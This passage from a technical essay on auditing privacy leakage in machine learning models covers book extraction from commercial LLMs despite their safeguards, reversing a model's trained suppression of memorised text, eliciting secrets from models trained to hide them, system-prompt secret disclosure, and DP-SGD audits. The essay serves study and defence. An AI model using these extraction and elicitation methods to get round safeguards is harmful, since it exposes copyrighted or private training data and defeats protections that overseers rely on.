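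*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports similar results for commercial models, which usually have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers recovered 97.5% of one book nearly word for word. The longest continuous passages they got from the Harry Potter book were:

| Model | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9,070 words |
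| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6,658 words |
| Grok 3 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 821 words |

Each figure is a minimum. GPT-4.1 may have memorised less of the book than the other models, or its safeguards may have been harder to get past.

Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, studied the chat version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained in a way that suppressed recitation of memorised text. A person who simply asked it for passages could have concluded that it remembered little. Following earlier work, Ma and colleagues undid this suppression, and the model again reproduced text from books, so the safeguards had made the text harder to extract without removing it. They traced the reversal to changes in a tiny fraction of the weights.

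These results don't show that a model would recite one patient's letter. Ma and colleagues could reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* as a whole but had uneven success with other books, and extraction rates rose with a book's popularity. Popular books probably appear many times in the training data, in full and in quotations. The amount of text recovered varies a lot even among famous books. The study of commercial models recovered about 3,700 words, or 1.3%, of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3.

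### Why the tests disagree about the same model

In membership inference, the attacker already has the text and only tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. In extraction, the attacker has to get the text out of the model. Reconstruction is in between, because the attacker knows part of a record and tries to recover the rest. A model can fail one of these tests and pass another.

Suppose training on a letter raises the probability that the model would write it from 10^−60 to 10^−50. If models trained without the letter all stay close to 10^−60, this ten-billion-fold increase could make it obvious that the letter was in the training data, even though the probability is still so low that nobody will ever see the model write the letter by chance.

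For one of their models, Hayes and colleagues could identify many training texts that would be very hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that the LiRA attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. The researchers then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even for the most extractable training text, the probability was about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need around 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it.

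Membership inference and reconstruction also require different canaries. In Mitchell and colleagues' model audit, membership inference worked best on emails generated at high temperatures, while reconstruction worked best on those generated at moderate temperatures. Reconstruction differs because a model is more likely to complete a text that resembles its usual output.

Extraction can also appear to succeed without any leak, if the secret is easy to guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, worked out where this becomes a problem. Let κ be the attacker's chance of guessing the secret without it being in the training data. Under differential privacy,

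probability of extraction ≤ e^ε · κ + δ

This is the same inequality that limits membership inference, with κ in place of the false positive rate. For a random four-digit code, κ is 1 in 10,000, so at ε = 4 and a negligible δ the attacker succeeds at most 0.55% of the time. For a secret with two equally likely values, such as whether a test came back positive, κ is ½ and the inequality does not rule out extraction every time.

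κ must be at most 1 in 546 (9.09 bits of uncertainty) to keep extraction below 10% at ε = 4. Che and colleagues checked this threshold on a Pythia model fine-tuned at ε = 4. Guessing from context alone reproduced 32.1% of the canaries that were easier to guess than the threshold and none of the 39 that were harder. Recovering an easily guessed canary therefore does not show that the model memorised it.

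Che and colleagues also planted different kinds of leak in language models and ran standard audits on all of them, but no single audit caught every leak. Some models output a short secret every time they were suitably queried, yet the best of five common membership scores detected only 8% to 23% of those secrets at a false positive rate of 5%. LiRA detected them reliably, but it missed a leak in another system that the researchers had designed to evade it. In a different model, membership inference identified the secrets perfectly, but the researchers recovered only one in 16 of them with 16 guesses at each.

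A check that a model has forgotten something can fail in the same way. Che and colleagues applied two published "unlearning" methods until a standard test no longer detected the planted text. A different query still recovered it in 81% to 100% of attempts. They arranged these leaks deliberately and controlled the training or the deployed system, so the results show what audits can miss, but they don't measure how often ordinary training produces such leaks.

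### Models trained to keep a secret

When auditors don't know whether a model has a secret, they can't tell a failed test from a correct one. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, removed that uncertainty by training models to hide something specific:

- One gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word itself was not in the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints.
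- One answers every question as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.
- One follows a coded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction means. Here the secret comes from the prompt, and training taught the model only to follow and hide it.

The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. For example, they asked the word model to give hints about a word of its choice, and it consistently chose the secret one. All three models did about as well on such tasks as an ordinary model given the secret.

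The auditor was a smaller language model. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it one exchange with the secret-keeping model, plus the output of whichever method they were testing. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the instruction. A random guess at the gender would be right half the time.

When the questions asked directly for the secret, results depended on both the method and the model:

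| Type of access | User's gender and coded instruction | Secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, best methods | Over 90% success | Largely ineffective |
| Black-box, other methods | Little or no improvement | Largely ineffective |
| White-box, reading internal activity | Better than the conversation alone, below the best black-box methods | Largely ineffective |

The best black-box methods needed more control over the conversation than most chatbots give their users. An auditor with white-box access can do everything a black-box auditor can, so the methods for reading the model's internals must have scored lower because they missed information that was available. Cywiński and colleagues suggest one reason. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may be absent from its internal activity during that answer, although it is still stored in the weights.

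Each method rarely extracted the secret word, even though the model certainly had it. Training had strongly suppressed that particular English word, and the success rate rose notably when the researchers combined methods to get around the suppression. An auditor who didn't know the model had a secret might have taken the initial failures as evidence that it had none.

Planted secrets can also make a method seem more effective than it is. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models almost entirely on material about the secret. This biased the models' internal activity towards the secret, and white-box methods worked unrealistically well on the word model. The advantage disappeared after they mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation. They expect that secrets learned through longer, more complex training could be harder to find.

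In a larger test from November 2026, researchers put a protected secret into the hidden instructions of 363 models and got 296 of them, or 82%, to disclose it (*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, 2026). The secret was only in the prompt, so the test doesn't measure what the models memorised in training. Every model had received the secret, so the attacks on the other 67 can't have failed for lack of a secret to find, but the researchers don't count those models as robust.

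## What can a failed attack certify, and how should an audit report it?

A failed attack supports only the claim that this attack, with this access and on these records, succeeds no more often than a stated rate. That rate is an upper confidence limit, from the same binomial calculation that gives the lower limit for a successful attack. How informative the claim is depends first on the number of trials.

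### How small a leak the test could have found

With n independent guesses, chance typically shifts the measured accuracy by 0.5/√n. For most schemes, Calderon and colleagues tested each network on a total of 600,000 ciphertexts, which gives a standard error of about 0.065 percentage points. They used 30 million for RC4. To pass their corrected threshold, a result must be about 3.7 standard errors from 50%.

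On RC4 the four networks beat chance by about 0.13 points on average. An excess of that size would fare very differently in the two tests:

| Test ciphertexts | Standard error | Excess of 0.13 points, in standard errors | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 (ML-KEM, HQC and others) | 0.065 points | 2 | about 5% |
| 30 million (RC4) | 0.009 points | 14 | almost 100% |

A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a leak of a given size. If ML-KEM had leaked as much to these networks as RC4 did, the test would have missed it about 19 times out of 20. Reaching 80% power would have required about three million test ciphertexts. Even that estimate assumes that the networks had learned the pattern, but they trained on ten times as many ciphertexts for RC4 as for the other schemes.

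The highest of the four accuracies on ML-KEM was 50.08%. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about 50.19%, or an advantage of just under 0.004. The test shows that these networks, trained on a million ciphertexts per run and without the public key, gained almost nothing on average under three keys. It is weaker evidence of how such a network would do under a fourth key. A large sample also doesn't guarantee power, since Dani and colleagues' test would have found nothing at any sample size.

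A lower bound of zero on ε can be even less informative. Suppose an attack flags 11 of 1,000 models trained with a canary and one of 1,000 trained without it. The measured rates give an ε of ln 11, or about 2.4, but the lower bound after the Clopper-Pearson correction is zero. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* points out that training more models doesn't help if the counts stay this small. The opposite confidence limits on the same counts allow an ε of about 6.7. An auditor who reports only "at least zero" leaves out that the data fit anything from no leak to a very large one.

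### Making a failure more informative

Before reporting a null result, the auditor should run a positive control, which shows that the test can detect a known leak. The control is convincing only if it uses the same amount of data as the real test and a leak about as small as the ones that matter. Plain RSA in Calderon and colleagues' paper is too easy to serve as a control, because every network scored 100% on it. RC4's leak is faint enough, but the networks were tested on it with 50 times as much data as on the schemes where they failed. The best control in the paper is AES with a counter that resets every 10,000 encryptions, a flaw that every network detected at the standard sample size.

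A control shows only that an attack can detect leaks of the same kind. For example, the networks that recognised repeated ciphertexts failed to distinguish the RSA pair, which anyone with the public key could have told apart.

The auditor should also plant canaries that the model is likely to memorise, as Aerni et al. and Panda et al. did, and adapt the attack to any defence.

Giving the attack more access than a real attacker would have also helps, because the best attack with access to the model's weights is at least as strong as the best one without it. An auditor's own attack may still make poor use of that access, as Cywiński and colleagues' white-box methods did.

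### Methods that find the best attack eventually

Some learning methods are certain to approach the best possible attack if they get enough data. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) uses them to measure how much a system reveals about a secret by estimating the Bayes risk, the error rate of the best possible guesser. For two equally likely sources, the Bayes risk equals (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, so the distance can be calculated from the risk.

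A learning method is universally consistent if, for any system, its error rate approaches the Bayes risk as the number of examples grows. When a system has a finite number of outputs, counting how often each output occurs with each secret has this property. A nearest-neighbour rule, which looks at the most similar outputs seen so far, also has it if the number of neighbours it consults grows slowly with the number of examples.

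Cherubin and colleagues counted how many examples each method needed before its estimate converged:

| System | Counting | One neighbour | Growing number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 100 secrets and 100 outputs | 10,070 | 10,070 | 10,070 |
| Smooth noise, 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| "Spiky", 2 secrets and 10,000 outputs | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |
| Real locations in San Francisco, with noise | did not converge | did not converge | 19,948 |

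With smooth noise, similar outputs tend to come from the same secret, so looking at a neighbouring output cuts the data needed by a factor of about 100. The researchers designed the spiky system so that neighbouring outputs would be misleading.

By the "no free lunch" theorem, every learning method has the same expected error as random guessing on outputs it has not seen before, averaged evenly over all possible systems. Given any two methods, each converges faster than the other on some system. Cherubin and colleagues conclude that no estimator has guaranteed accuracy on a finite sample, and they recommend trying several.

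The researchers knew the true Bayes risk of their artificial systems, so they could see when an estimate had reached it. An auditor of an AI model sees only a curve of error against sample size. If the curve is flat at 50%, there may be no leak, or the method may not have begun to detect one. On the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, for example, the curve would stay flat for longer than anyone could wait.

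Systems with few possible outputs are an exception. If a program can give only four answers, 10,000 independent runs on each side are enough to estimate the TV with an average error below 0.02, and a suitable confidence limit then applies to every attacker who sees one answer. But the number of runs must be much larger than the number of possible outputs, so this method doesn't work for a program that returns text or model weights.

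### The upper bound has to come from a proof

For larger systems, a limit on what every attacker could achieve has to come from a proof. DP-SGD has such a proof, and auditors have tried hard to measure how close real leakage comes to it. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, attacked it with six adversaries, each more powerful than the one before:

| Attack | What the adversary sees | What the adversary controls |
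|---|---|---|
| API access | The finished model's answers | Nothing, since the target is a random record |
| Static poisoning | The finished model | One specially made record |
| Intermediate | The model after every step | One specially made record |
| Adaptive | The model after every step | A record that changes during training |
| Gradient | The model after every step | The record's direct effect on the weights |
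| Dataset | The model after every step | That effect, and all the other records |

The weakest adversary detected little leakage. On CIFAR-10, with a proven ε of 4, it flagged 1.7% of the models trained with the record and 0.2% of those trained without it, which gave a lower bound on ε of 0.31. On handwritten digits it did no significantly better than chance. Nasr and colleagues considered two explanations, that the proof was too pessimistic or that the attack was too weak. The strongest adversary's result on the digits supported the second explanation, because its lower bound matched the proven ε of 2.

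When the two bounds meet, they determine the leakage, at least for an adversary with those powers. Nobody can then prove a smaller ε for the same procedure without assuming a weaker adversary.

The match doesn't show how much an outsider can learn. For the CIFAR-10 model, the true ε for someone with only API access could be anywhere from 0.31 to 4. Nasr and colleagues think real deployments probably leak less than the proof allows, which is plausible, but their weak attacks can't establish it. Running only 1,000 trials also capped the lower bound any attack could give at 5.60, so even a perfect attack would have left a gap on their models with a proven ε of 10.

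The adversary that matched the proof had to construct the whole training set. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, came close to the proven limit on ordinary datasets, with two training runs instead of thousands. Their auditor watches every step of training:

1. The trainer computes one noisy update that includes a canary's contribution and one that doesn't.
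2. The auditor measures how far each update points in the canary's direction.
3. After rescaling, the scores average 1 with the canary and 0 without it, with the same amount of noise around both.

A thousand steps therefore supply a thousand trials of each kind.

The auditor can also use the fact that the noise is Gaussian. For a single noisy step with an ε of 1 and a δ of 10^−5, the best possible attack that flags 23% of non-members flags only about 31% of members. The usual formula turns those rates into an ε of 0.3. An auditor who knows the noise is Gaussian can calculate the amount of noise from the same two rates, and from that work out that ε is 1. In one comparison, this method came close to the true value with 1,000 observations, while the usual formula needed 100 million.

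These audits depend on access that an outsider would not have. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* gives examples where the Gaussian shortcut is wrong, because training uses a random sample of records at each step or because the attacker sees only the final result. Nasr and colleagues chose their threshold using the same scores they used for the bound, which they acknowledge is "technically not valid". They expect this to matter little in the Gaussian case, where nearly every threshold gives the same result.

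A proof covers only the procedure it was written for. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard proof stops at a noisy sum of the records' contributions. Many programs then divide this sum by the expected or actual number of records in the step. That number can depend on whether the target's record is in the dataset, so the division slightly changes the size of the noise.

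The change in the noise is tiny in any one weight, but an adversary can combine evidence from many weights. Suppose a model has ten million weights and every step uses all 1,000 records in the dataset. Adding a record changes the size of the noise by about 0.1%. An adversary who knows the other records can estimate that size to within about 0.02% from ten million samples, and so can tell whether the record was added even if it contributes nothing to the sum.

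Wang and colleagues audited the implementations of four published training methods, three of them built on Meta's Opacus library. All four leaked more than the claimed guarantee allowed. The audits used small datasets because such precise tests take too much computation on large ones. Cebere and colleagues had said that a related problem in Opacus shrinks as the dataset grows, but Wang and colleagues found in their analysis that the guarantee can be significantly weaker than claimed even for large datasets. A developer with a proof of the guarantee therefore still needs audits, because they can show that the code doesn't satisfy it, though they can't confirm that it does.

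### When training targets the audit

In August 2026, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* proposed treating the measured lower bound as a goal in its own right, with developers designing training to reduce it alongside the proven limit. The motivation is that private models with a strong guarantee are often inaccurate, and those accurate enough to use tend to have an ε so large that the guarantee means little.

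Their method adds a filter to DP-SGD. In each pass through the data, the filter discards the few records in each class that would change the model's weights most. It scores each record using only that record and the privately trained model, so the researchers could prove that the filter leaves ε unchanged. By the end of training, it had discarded 8.3% of the handwritten digits and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of 25 settings.

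The measured bounds fell much further. With a proven ε of 10, and 200 models trained with each canary and 200 without, they were:

| Canary | Data | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the model | Digits | 3.03 | 0 |
| Image altered to fool the model | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Mislabelled image | Digits | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Mislabelled image | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
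| Image in the data's least common direction | Digits | 3.46 | 0 |
| Image in the data's least common direction | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |

These figures rely on the Gaussian shortcut and on choosing the best threshold afterwards, both of which tend to raise the bound. Choosing the threshold on separate models instead often made the bounds for ordinary DP-SGD three to ten times lower. The comparison between the columns is more trustworthy than the individual numbers.

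The filter works so well here because auditors choose canaries that stand out, and the filter removes such records. A record discarded early has little chance to affect the model, so the protection for these canaries is probably real. But the audit now provides little evidence about the records that stay in, for which the proven ε is still 10.

The researchers tried to break their own defence. They first reproduced Aerni and colleagues' attack on HAMP, with its true positive rate (TPR) of 28.5%, and then ran the same attack on a version of their filter without the added noise, where the TPR was 0.95%. The attack on HAMP is a proper positive control, although the two models were not trained in exactly the same way.

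They also tried to design a canary that would evade the filter. At best, the filter caught it after about 17 of the 100 passes instead of 6. This failure is weak evidence for the defence, because the designed canary was poor even without the filter, giving a bound of 1.96 compared with 2.45 for the image they started from.

An attack with more power did succeed. The researchers inserted 500 canaries that pushed the model in one direction and 600 that each pushed the opposite way with five-sixths of the strength, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the 500 stronger canaries, so the push from the other 600 was no longer cancelled. The lower bound on ε for the canaries as a group rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. This doesn't contradict the proven ε of 10, because a group of 1,100 records can leak far more than one record. The attacker has to know the filter's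 settings and directly control the canaries' effect on the weights. The researchers failed to achieve the same result with ordinary inputs.

So the same change to training can reduce the leakage measured by standard audits to zero and make another attack stronger. The researchers say that their measure is not a formal guarantee, and they expect it to change as people invent new attacks. Their proposal is a reasonable way to encourage better attacks and defences. But a low measured value becomes weaker evidence of low leakage once developers optimise for it, because they will keep whatever defeats the known attacks, whether or not it also stops unknown ones. A developer who reports such a value should report the proven ε beside it and include results from attacks that nobody used while designing the defence.

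### Do membership tests exaggerate the danger?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that the usual error is in the opposite direction. They reviewed 13 well-known attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and looked for any that would threaten somebody in practice. They set four requirements for the attacks:

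- The model is not badly overfitted, meaning that its accuracy on training data is at most ten points above its accuracy on new data.
- The model's accuracy is within 5% of the best known.
- When one candidate in ten is a member, at least 95% of the records that the attack flags are members.
- The attack is affordable, which excludes any that trains two or more extra models.

No attack met all four requirements. Only 16 of the 61 combinations met the third. LiRA failed it on shopping records, where only 82% of the records it flagged would be members.

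Jebreel and colleagues add an argument that doesn't depend on any particular attack. If the training data covers only part of a population, a matching record might belong to somebody else, so the target can plausibly deny any conclusion about their private details. Membership is already known if the data covers everybody. They conclude that defences such as differential privacy often reduce accuracy by more than the risk justifies, and that regulators may be overestimating the risk.

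An auditor who plants the most detectable record and trains 128 extra models is measuring what training reveals. A high figure doesn't mean that a real attacker could get the same result, so the audit doesn't measure harm.

But their review can't show that good models are safe. Only seven of the 61 combinations involved a model that met both quality requirements, and for 24 the original papers didn't report enough to assess overfitting. Good models have mostly not been tested, which is even weaker evidence of safety than a failed attack. The argument about deniability is also weak for the hospital, where being in the training data already means being a patient, and an attacker who is 82% sure of that can still do damage. Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership alone can reveal a diagnosis in such cases. They limit their conclusions to predictive models, and note that language models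 do memorise and leak training data.

### What regulators ask for

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, says in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the training subjects' personal data from it, and very unlikely that users could obtain such data through their queries. The assessment has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. That phrase comes from Recital 26 of the EU's data protection law, which mentions cost, time and available technology. Jebreel and colleagues base their affordability requirement on it.

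The Opinion sets no numerical limit and leaves the decision to national regulators, case by case. They may consider, among other evidence, whether the model resists known attacks, including membership inference and extraction. A null result is therefore evidence, but it isn't sufficient alone, because "very unlikely" is a claim about the upper limit on likelihood, including for attacks the developer never tried.

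The US standards agency NIST publishes guidelines, SP 800-226, for evaluating claimed guarantees of differential privacy. They highlight the size of ε, whether the guarantee protects a single record or everything a person contributed, and implementation mistakes that can void it. A valid guarantee proves an upper bound on leakage, but the guidelines are of little help with a model trained without such a guarantee.

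Ideally, the hospital should prepare both a privacy proof and audits. A small proven ε limits what attackers can learn even through attacks that nobody has tried, and audits test whether the code provides the proven guarantee. If the hospital has only audits, it should say so.

### Wording for a null result

Calderon and colleagues come close to a good wording when they write that their procedures "did not detect a statistically significant classification advantage", but this wording omits how large an advantage would have to be for them to detect it. A failed attack cannot support the stronger claims that a model is "secure" or "private", or that it "does not memorise".

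If the hospital's model were small enough to retrain many times, its auditor could write the following, here with invented figures:

> We tested whether the model reveals that a particular letter was in its training data. We used an artificial letter that earlier trials on separate models had shown to be the easiest of 25 to detect. We trained 1,000 models with it and 1,000 without it. The attack could query the finished models for the probability of the letter's text but could not see their weights, and we fixed its threshold in advance. It flagged 12 of the models trained with the letter and 10 of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At 95% confidence, its true positive rate is at most 2.1% and its false positive rate at least 0.48%, so its advantage on this letter is at most about 0.016. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting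 a true positive rate of 3%. As a control, we trained another 1,000 models, each on ten copies of the letter, and the same attack flagged 640 of them. These limits apply only to this attack on this letter. Another attack, access to the weights or a different letter might reveal more, and we have no proven upper bound on what the model leaks.
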